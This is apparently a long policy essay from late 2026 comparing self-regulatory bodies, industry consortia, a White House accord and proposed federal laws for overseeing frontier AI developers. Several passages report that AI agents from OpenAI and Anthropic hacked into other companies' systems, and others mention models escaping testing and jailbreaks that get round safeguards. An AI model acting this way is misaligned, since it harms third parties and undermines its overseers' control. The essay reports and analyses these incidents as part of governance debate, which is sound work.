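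The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The supervisor would approve the budget, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. Thomas prefers this to fees from developers because it spreads the cost widely and gives any one developer less influence over the body's funds. The levy would not fully separate the body's funding from developers, since Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models. Still, companies would find it harder to withhold a levy fixed by law than a donation.

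Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across the companies, similar to NERC's committee of technical experts. They could raise new risks directly with the board. The officers might need a licence from the body to approve a safety evaluation, so an officer who signed off on bad work would risk losing the licence as well as the job. An officer who refused to sign could turn to colleagues outside the company.

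### Whether the largest members would take it over

FINRA's record gives critics grounds for complaint. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn also reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so for risky brokerages, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

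Thomas accepts that capture is a danger but says every form of regulation faces it, and that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. He also expects an AI body to be easier to watch because it might have only a dozen members, all of them famous, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide a fraud among thousands of brokerages. But a dozen powerful companies can coordinate more easily than 3,000 small ones, and a body that depends on their engineers will find it hard to offend several of them at once. Thomas relies partly on rivalry to prevent this. A rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want it enforced. Rivalry works less well when a rule is a heavy burden for all of them.

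People with experience of government testing have raised similar doubts. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. They call a body modelled on FINRA a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they would not let the industry pay for all of it, comparing that arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. They also consider an independent majority on the board insufficient, because the public members' interests can shift over time and change the board's priorities.

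Under their alternative, money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit their money and access to their models together for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw either one. The access would cover models they use only internally. Nguyen and colleagues note that an evaluator currently sees what a developer chooses to show it, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The alternative deals with conflicts of interest better than Thomas's board does, but it leaves open who outside the industry would provide the money.

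They also doubt that anyone can yet test a frontier model well enough to certify it. Test results have uncertainties that nobody reports, and the model may have changed since the test. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. This supports Google's cautious start more than Hassabis's plan to make models pass a test, although he would make the test compulsory only after it has been shown to work.

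### Presidential control and the limits on delegation

The SEC and the energy commission were designed to have some independence from the White House. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of such agencies at will. Thomas therefore proposes making the body's board independent instead of its supervisor, since a president cannot dismiss the directors of a private non-profit.

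He would split CAISI and build the supervisor, a new agency within the Commerce Department, around CAISI's work on testing models before release. On 21 July, nine days before his article appeared, Kahn reported that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

A board that the president cannot dismiss would still need an agency he controls to approve its rules and budget. A hostile supervisor could refuse to approve a rule or rewrite it to suit a favoured company. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the law, make it give reasons, require public comment on its requests and let the courts settle disputes. These safeguards would make interference slower and more visible. They would not help much if the supervisor lost interest, because nobody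 can make a reluctant agency threaten to write rules.

The private nondelegation doctrine makes it hard to solve this problem by giving the supervisor less power. It bars Congress from giving governmental power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. Rules written by a self-regulatory organisation therefore need government approval, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to change them. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind horse racing's self-regulatory body because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the body's rules. Congress gave the commission that power the following month, but the lawsuits continued.

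Enforcement raises the same problem. In November 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that suspended a model on its own authority could expect a similar lawsuit, and the developer might keep selling the model until the supervisor had reviewed the case. Thomas leaves suspensions mainly to the supervisor, which makes his scheme easier to defend in court but gives the most urgent decisions to the part of the system most exposed to politics.

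### Ball's competing certifiers

Having several bodies would reduce dependence on any one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. A developer could choose its certifier or do without one. A developer that opted in would undergo annual audits by its certifier and gain a safe harbour, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages.

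The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a system escaped during internal testing. Ball also considers ending the full protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer might have only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

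He wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI. One might rely on automated monitoring while another specialised in open-weight models. Competition should also hold down the cost of compliance, which tends to rise under a single regulator. He would have certifiers oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because thresholds for models soon go out of date. Many thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

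Competition among certifiers might instead reward the most lenient. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke a negligent certifier's licence, in which case every developer it has certified would lose protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid lax certifiers and to watch their certifier's other clients.

Thomas objects that this pressure would be weak in certifiers with few members, such as the specialised ones Ball hopes for. If most leading developers instead used the same certifier, the commission would hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

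A deeper problem with Ball's scheme is the incentive to join. A safe harbour is most valuable to a developer that fears being sued for damages it could pay. Thomas notes that developers may discount liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay for one anyway. The scheme would therefore encourage them to guard against ordinary misuse but give them much less reason to submit to tests for the worst outcomes, which a supervised body with compulsory membership is meant to prevent. However, Ball's scheme would need less from the government. Ball designed it so that a single state could enact it, and the commission would license certifiers without writing detailed rules for developers.

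### The stalled White House order

Compulsory membership needs an act of Congress. Thomas thinks that before Congress acts, the president could prepare for it by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which could also exempt their cooperation from antitrust law. The body could then draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them, though a developer that did not care about government contracts could decline to join.

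During the summer the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen a draft and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*).

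The later explanations for the delay also come from The Information's unnamed sources. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) wrote that the draft had failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, 李 attributed the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be true, since opposition from two prominent executives would have strengthened the officials who disliked the plan.

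The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved, according to 李. By late September the three companies were planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government supervisor.

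## The case for a body run by the developers alone

Companies acting alone have some advantages over a supervised body, even though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a body of their own, SAFA, only after the White House order stalled. The companies own the models and the computing power needed to test them, and they employ many of the people who know best how the models fail. They could adopt a common test on the day they agreed on it, while a supervised body with compulsory membership would have to wait for Congress.

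Companies may also be more open in private. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a developer's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers even if they would block its publication.

The developers also share an interest in preventing an accident that would discredit them all. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, which asked about AI companies in general, found that 73% of Americans worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October, Microsoft's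 president, Brad Smith, said that companies obviously needed to "step up" and that the public had to have confidence in safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Even when all developers have an interest in avoiding accidents, one of them can profit by taking a risk. Suppose a serious accident would cost each of six developers $50 billion, and one of them can earn $1 billion by skipping a test, which raises the chance of that accident by 1 percentage point. Its own expected loss is $500 million, so it profits from skipping the test, but the expected loss across all six is $3 billion. The other five would gain from a body that could detect the skipped test and make the company pay for it.

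### The precedents in aviation and nuclear power

Voluntary bodies have helped to improve safety in aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can kill many people. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories to argue that industry consortia were key to these improvements. They think similar initiatives could use the expertise and money of frontier developers to reduce the risks of AI without burdening the companies excessively.

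Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for consortia and two for national regulators. Even their case for voluntary initiatives therefore leaves some of the work to governments.

The precedents in aviation and nuclear power give more support to a developers' body that works alongside a regulator than to one that replaces it. Airlines and reactor operators need a licence to operate, and a regulator can take it away. A member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that ignores its peers, for example, must still satisfy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No US statute requires a frontier developer to hold a licence before it releases a model, so a developer that ignores its peers may have nobody else to satisfy.

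### A consortium with outside evaluators

An early proposal for AI would have brought developers and the people who test their models into one body. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was a response to a shortage of independent testing and a lack of coordination among testers. It listed six outside organisations that evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks. Only one, the Alignment Research Center, was publicly known to work with developers, namely Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluators working with developers also seemed to concentrate on extreme dangers and neglect slower harms to society, such as those caused by AI's interaction with economic and political forces.

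Much of the proposal aims to reduce the number of separate agreements. Six developers dealing individually with six evaluators would need 36 agreements on access, confidentiality and methods, but only twelve if they all dealt with a consortium instead. Regulators would also have one place to go for results. The consortium would decide which evaluations were most urgent, delegate them to evaluators and handle accreditation. It might also coordinate developers' responses when an evaluation found a serious danger, and help manage their responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out the safety measures their models will need as they become more capable.

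Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not trust developers to evaluate their AI systems by themselves. They criticised a suggestion from researchers, including staff at one of the laboratories, that developers should do most of the capability testing while other parties took responsibility for misuse and wider social effects. They thought this might look as if the laboratories were trying to escape the consequences of their products, and wanted outside evaluation of capabilities, misuse and social effects.

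The following year Gruetzemacher co-authored *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), which warned that new auditing standards could do harm if they proliferated, conflicted with one another and were ignored. It proposed a standing board to develop and update standards. This is a reason to prefer one body to several, but the board would need enough credibility for outside auditors and companies to adopt its standards. Three competitors would find it harder to earn that credibility than a consortium that included independent evaluators.

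### The Frontier Model Forum

The main existing developers' body is the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. It has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations, according to its executive director, Chris Meserole (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

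In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) gives three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a way to corrupt the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be behind them.
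- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in developing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. The companies spent about a year with their lawyers defining what they could share and arranging legal protections. Before signing, they tried a simpler arrangement in which the Forum alerted researchers at other companies when Anthropic published jailbreaks or OpenAI reported on misuse of its models.

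The full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what consequences, if any, a member faces for withholding a finding.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned a trial of sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

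The update gives no number of reports and no example of a company that fixed a model because a rival had warned it. Some secrecy is necessary, since attackers could use a list of working jailbreaks. But the Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged, how many companies contributed them and how quickly the recipients responded, without describing any flaws. Without such figures, the update shows that the channel exists and that members have used it, but not that they share their most important findings.

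Incidents are also missing from the three categories. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, the developer might share the flaw that made this possible, but the agreement's published terms do not mention reporting the event itself. The Forum treats incident reporting as a related channel that others are developing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. It describes a developer's exchanges with government as potentially informal and shaped by what both sides agree is useful to share.

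Meserole told Congress in June that policymakers should strengthen channels like these instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He also wanted a few useful warnings to take priority over a large volume of technical data.

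Meserole's testimony also contains evidence that could support the opposite conclusion. He argued that the newest models' skill at cyberattacks followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, for instance, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models reached about 80% in early 2026, and then Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. But he also said that policymakers had known relatively little about the trend. By then, the Forum's members had been sharing information under an agreement that covered dangerous cyber capabilities for more than a year, and several also had their own arrangements with the US government. Their private channel may have worked well for the members, but it had not prepared the government for these advances.

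Meserole was also worried about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model, without permission, on the outputs of a rival's more powerful one. The copy acquires many of the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Forum members have a safety reason to help one another detect this, and also a commercial one, since the copies compete with their products. Good cooperation against distillation would therefore be weak evidence that a member would report its own embarrassing failure.

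### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA would go further than the Forum by setting standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September 2026.

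According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors, both organisations and individuals, and turn the companies' existing voluntary safety promises into specific standards of practice. The Chinese financial site 金融界 adds that SAFA would concentrate on concrete systems for testing and auditing instead of general ethical principles (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026)).

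These functions would fill some of the gaps in the Forum's work. Two developers may both promise "independent testing" but mean very different things. One might give an evaluator a month with a model whose safeguards are switched off, while the other allows a few days with the finished product. A common standard would let outsiders compare the developers. It would also make broken promises easier to spot, which is useful even if SAFA cannot punish anyone.

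Stan reported that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers, so it is still unclear whether it could punish anyone. The working group had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. SAFA would need only a small staff if it just accredited testers and set their methods. Running the tests itself would take engineers and a great deal of computing power, and SAFA would probably depend on its largest members for both.

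The leadership was also undecided. The working group had considered people from both political parties and from AI safety research for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Those considered included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. According to 金融界, the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

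Two candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it would be to find experts without ties to the industry. Beth Barnes runs METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and might itself want accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject far better than most outsiders who could fill the role, but either would have to stay out of some important decisions.

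Membership is the most contentious question. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but the working group had not decided who could join or on what terms. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. These companies could then face rules that their competitors had written. That danger led Thomas to have a supervisor set the threshold.

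Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails and said the dispute was about who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Some people in the industry similarly feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, and that doing so does not necessarily solve the problem. SAFA's founders already belong to a safety body with a similar purpose, so they will have to show why they need another. The best answer is that standards and accredited audits would produce something outsiders could check, which the Forum's confidential exchanges do not.

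The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had apparently not done so.

### The White House accord

A looser agreement has attracted more of the industry. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The signatories also agreed to work with auditors who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems.

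The accord includes Meta and xAI, neither of which was helping to plan SAFA, and Nvidia, whose chief executive had opposed new rules. It probably attracted such a range of companies because it requires so little of them. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

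If SAFA were ready in time, it could supply what the accord lacks, such as a definition of an independent auditor and a standard for the audit. Companies that have promised the president they will accept audits would find it awkward to reject every serious way of carrying them out, though they might still choose an easier one than SAFA's.

### Whether promises survive competition

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company will keep a voluntary promise only while its competitive position allows. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had taken such promises more seriously than most developers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause for the reason Thomas cited, that its competitors were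 not holding back.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and one fewer company trying to make them safe. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it promised to pause. Such a promise matters when developers are competing, and Anthropic's did not last under competition.

The decision can also be read as an argument for a consortium, since Anthropic objected to binding itself alone. A promise that took effect only once its main competitors made the same one would answer that objection. Amodei asked for roughly this in September, when he called for slower development and won support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. At the UN Security Council later that month, Altman said OpenAI would slow down.

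However, a joint promise has the same weakness if important competitors stay outside it. SAFA's members could all keep their word and still find that Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer was catching up. Each would then have the reason that Anthropic gave in February, and they might agree to relax the standard together. The public would find this harder to notice than one company breaking its promise, because every member would still be in compliance.

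The financial pressure on the companies is also growing. On the day of the White House accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and it announced many new products that day, including a personal assistant. Basu also recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, employees with the relevant expertise gave warnings and the company's managers overruled them. A consortium's standards would help in such a case only if employees could take their warnings to the consortium or an auditor could see those warnings.

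In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to outside audits, but asked the company to reverse a change made in February in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies produced the new frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that they were responding partly to the coming laws and not acting only voluntarily.

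A developer that publicly promises to pause can also be accused of breaking that promise, so companies may learn to promise less. A consortium could reduce this problem by holding all its members, including those that would prefer to say nothing, to the same published standard.

The body would still need a way to penalise members that broke the standard. Members could each deposit money that they would lose if an accredited auditor found a serious violation, or they could agree to let the auditor publish its findings without their consent. Companies could write either condition into a contract without waiting for Congress, if competition law allowed it. A developer that refused both would be asking the public to trust its own judgement about whether to keep a commitment, the same kind of judgement that led Anthropic to withdraw its promise.

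## The case for a government regulator

In June 2026, four months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the government stop the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. A consortium of companies could criticise a member, expel it or collect a contractual penalty, but it could not stop the member from releasing a model. A government can seek a court order, and executives who defy one can go to prison.

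The other main argument concerns who writes the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that developers know the most about their models and should advise the people who set safety standards. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It adds that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

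By the autumn, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, members of Congress were making the same case. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blamed Congress for letting social media companies regulate themselves and did not want it to repeat the mistake. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". That is not literally true, since brokerage firms do much of their own policing through FINRA, but they do so under the supervision of the SEC, and frontier developers have no such supervisor.

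A government also has resources that companies can't assemble. OpenAI listed some of them in June in its blueprint for a federal law: classified intelligence, experts on weapons and cyberattacks, and secure computers. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its tests with the companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replies that the list is a reason for the government to do the testing, since it could acquire the model access, methods and engineers it still lacks. Khan also warns that agencies don't yet have a workable way to share classified information with the people who test models.

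### Amodei's proposal

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He also thinks AI may one day be less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. That would call for harsher measures, but he does not want to design them yet.

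Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would test its models for the four dangers on Amodei's list, publish the results and issue a report on its overall risks every six months. It would also have to tell the government about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

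An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review that includes any disagreements. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

Anthropic proposes several ways to stop a model. In one, a government agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

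Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent abuse by confining the agency to those four grounds and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. That would make the agency considerably weaker than the FAA, which can ground an aircraft on its own findings. If government scientists spotted a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not stop the model on that basis.

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, is weaker still. It would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block them and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

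Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting small companies. But a start-up that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on research could then release a model as capable as Anthropic's without any evaluator seeing it.

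In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep up strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill much weaker than that description. Evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The bill required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

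The draft would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI, although Anthropic had written in June that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacted a rigorous federal regime. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that part. Hashim thinks the bill reflects the fears of a company that the government had already singled out. That may be so, but the episode also supports ARI's argument about authorship, because even a developer that sincerely wants regulation will tend to draft it with its own problems in mind.

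### The conditions set by Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI wants any federal law to meet six minimum conditions:

- Developers may advise on safety standards but may not set them alone.
- The standards are mandatory, and the government has the final authority to set and enforce them.
- Models must pass a substantive evaluation before they reach the public, and evaluation continues afterwards.
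- Clear rules determine when the government may restrict, pause or prohibit a model.
- Independent examiners check that developers meet the standards. The government does this itself at first, because no market of private examiners exists yet.
- Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if it satisfies the other conditions.

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* turned these conditions into a design for a regulator. Examiners would check separately whether each developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private organisations could eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself, because the result shapes the next set of rules. Google's plan for an industry body would start with the first check alone.

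The examiners would resemble the Federal Reserve's standing teams for the largest banks. Standards could become stricter with each review, but the level of safety they require could never fall. Every quarter, developers would tell the government in confidence how much of their AI research they had automated, including how much computing power they devoted to autonomous work and what share of that work's output a human had checked. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

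If private examiners emerge, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could take more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI insists that the examiners would not be a "self-regulating guild", because they could not write or interpret the standards and would have no governing body of their own.

### US practice in 2026

Until June 2026, the US government mostly relied on companies to volunteer for testing, since none had to sign a testing agreement with CAISI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, considered this voluntary approach an alternative to new legislation. Dean Ball, who also proposed the competing certifiers, and Kevin Frazier suggested that developers give CAISI a few weeks with any model that had materially new capabilities, and the institute endorsed their suggestion.

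Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in early June, was close to that idea. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The legal website Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute authorising it to do so, and that the courts would have quickly blocked any attempt.

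On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably had to withdraw the models from Americans too because it could not check every user's nationality.

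OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

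In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which most had promised to do in the White House accord.

These events show that a state can stop a release within days. But the government had published no standard, so Anthropic could not have tested its models against the government's criteria beforehand, and outsiders still can't tell whether the models that returned in July were any safer than those withdrawn in June.

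### The three proposals before Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that had gone further by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

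The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original in July with rules that varied by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version relies on independent verification organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would still need standards to measure models against, so this bill leaves the most room for an industry body. SAFA, for instance, could write those standards, although the bill would not make them binding.

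Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Although an industry body might still help develop tests or train verifiers, it could not decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would leave an industry body little to do but advise. The government would set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, a government office, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, a kind of slowdown that Hassabis wanted an industry body to coordinate.

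Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Pay, speed and political misuse

Critics of a government regulator doubt it could hire good enough staff. ARI proposes giving it the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. A hundred engineers at the salary Thomas estimates would cost less than a tenth of FINRA's budget, so funding the salaries should be easier than persuading Congress to allow them. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government team to assess them faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that does not yet exist.

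The slowness of rulemaking is a harder objection to answer. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Regulators have to publish draft rules, invite comments and give reasons for changes, which protects against capture but takes time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems may be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027.

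Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act therefore prefer private verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued that fixed rules won't work for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He argued that competing verifiers will work if they are answerable for real-world results. Amodei partly agrees with this criticism, accepting that regulators often lack the information to make good economic decisions.

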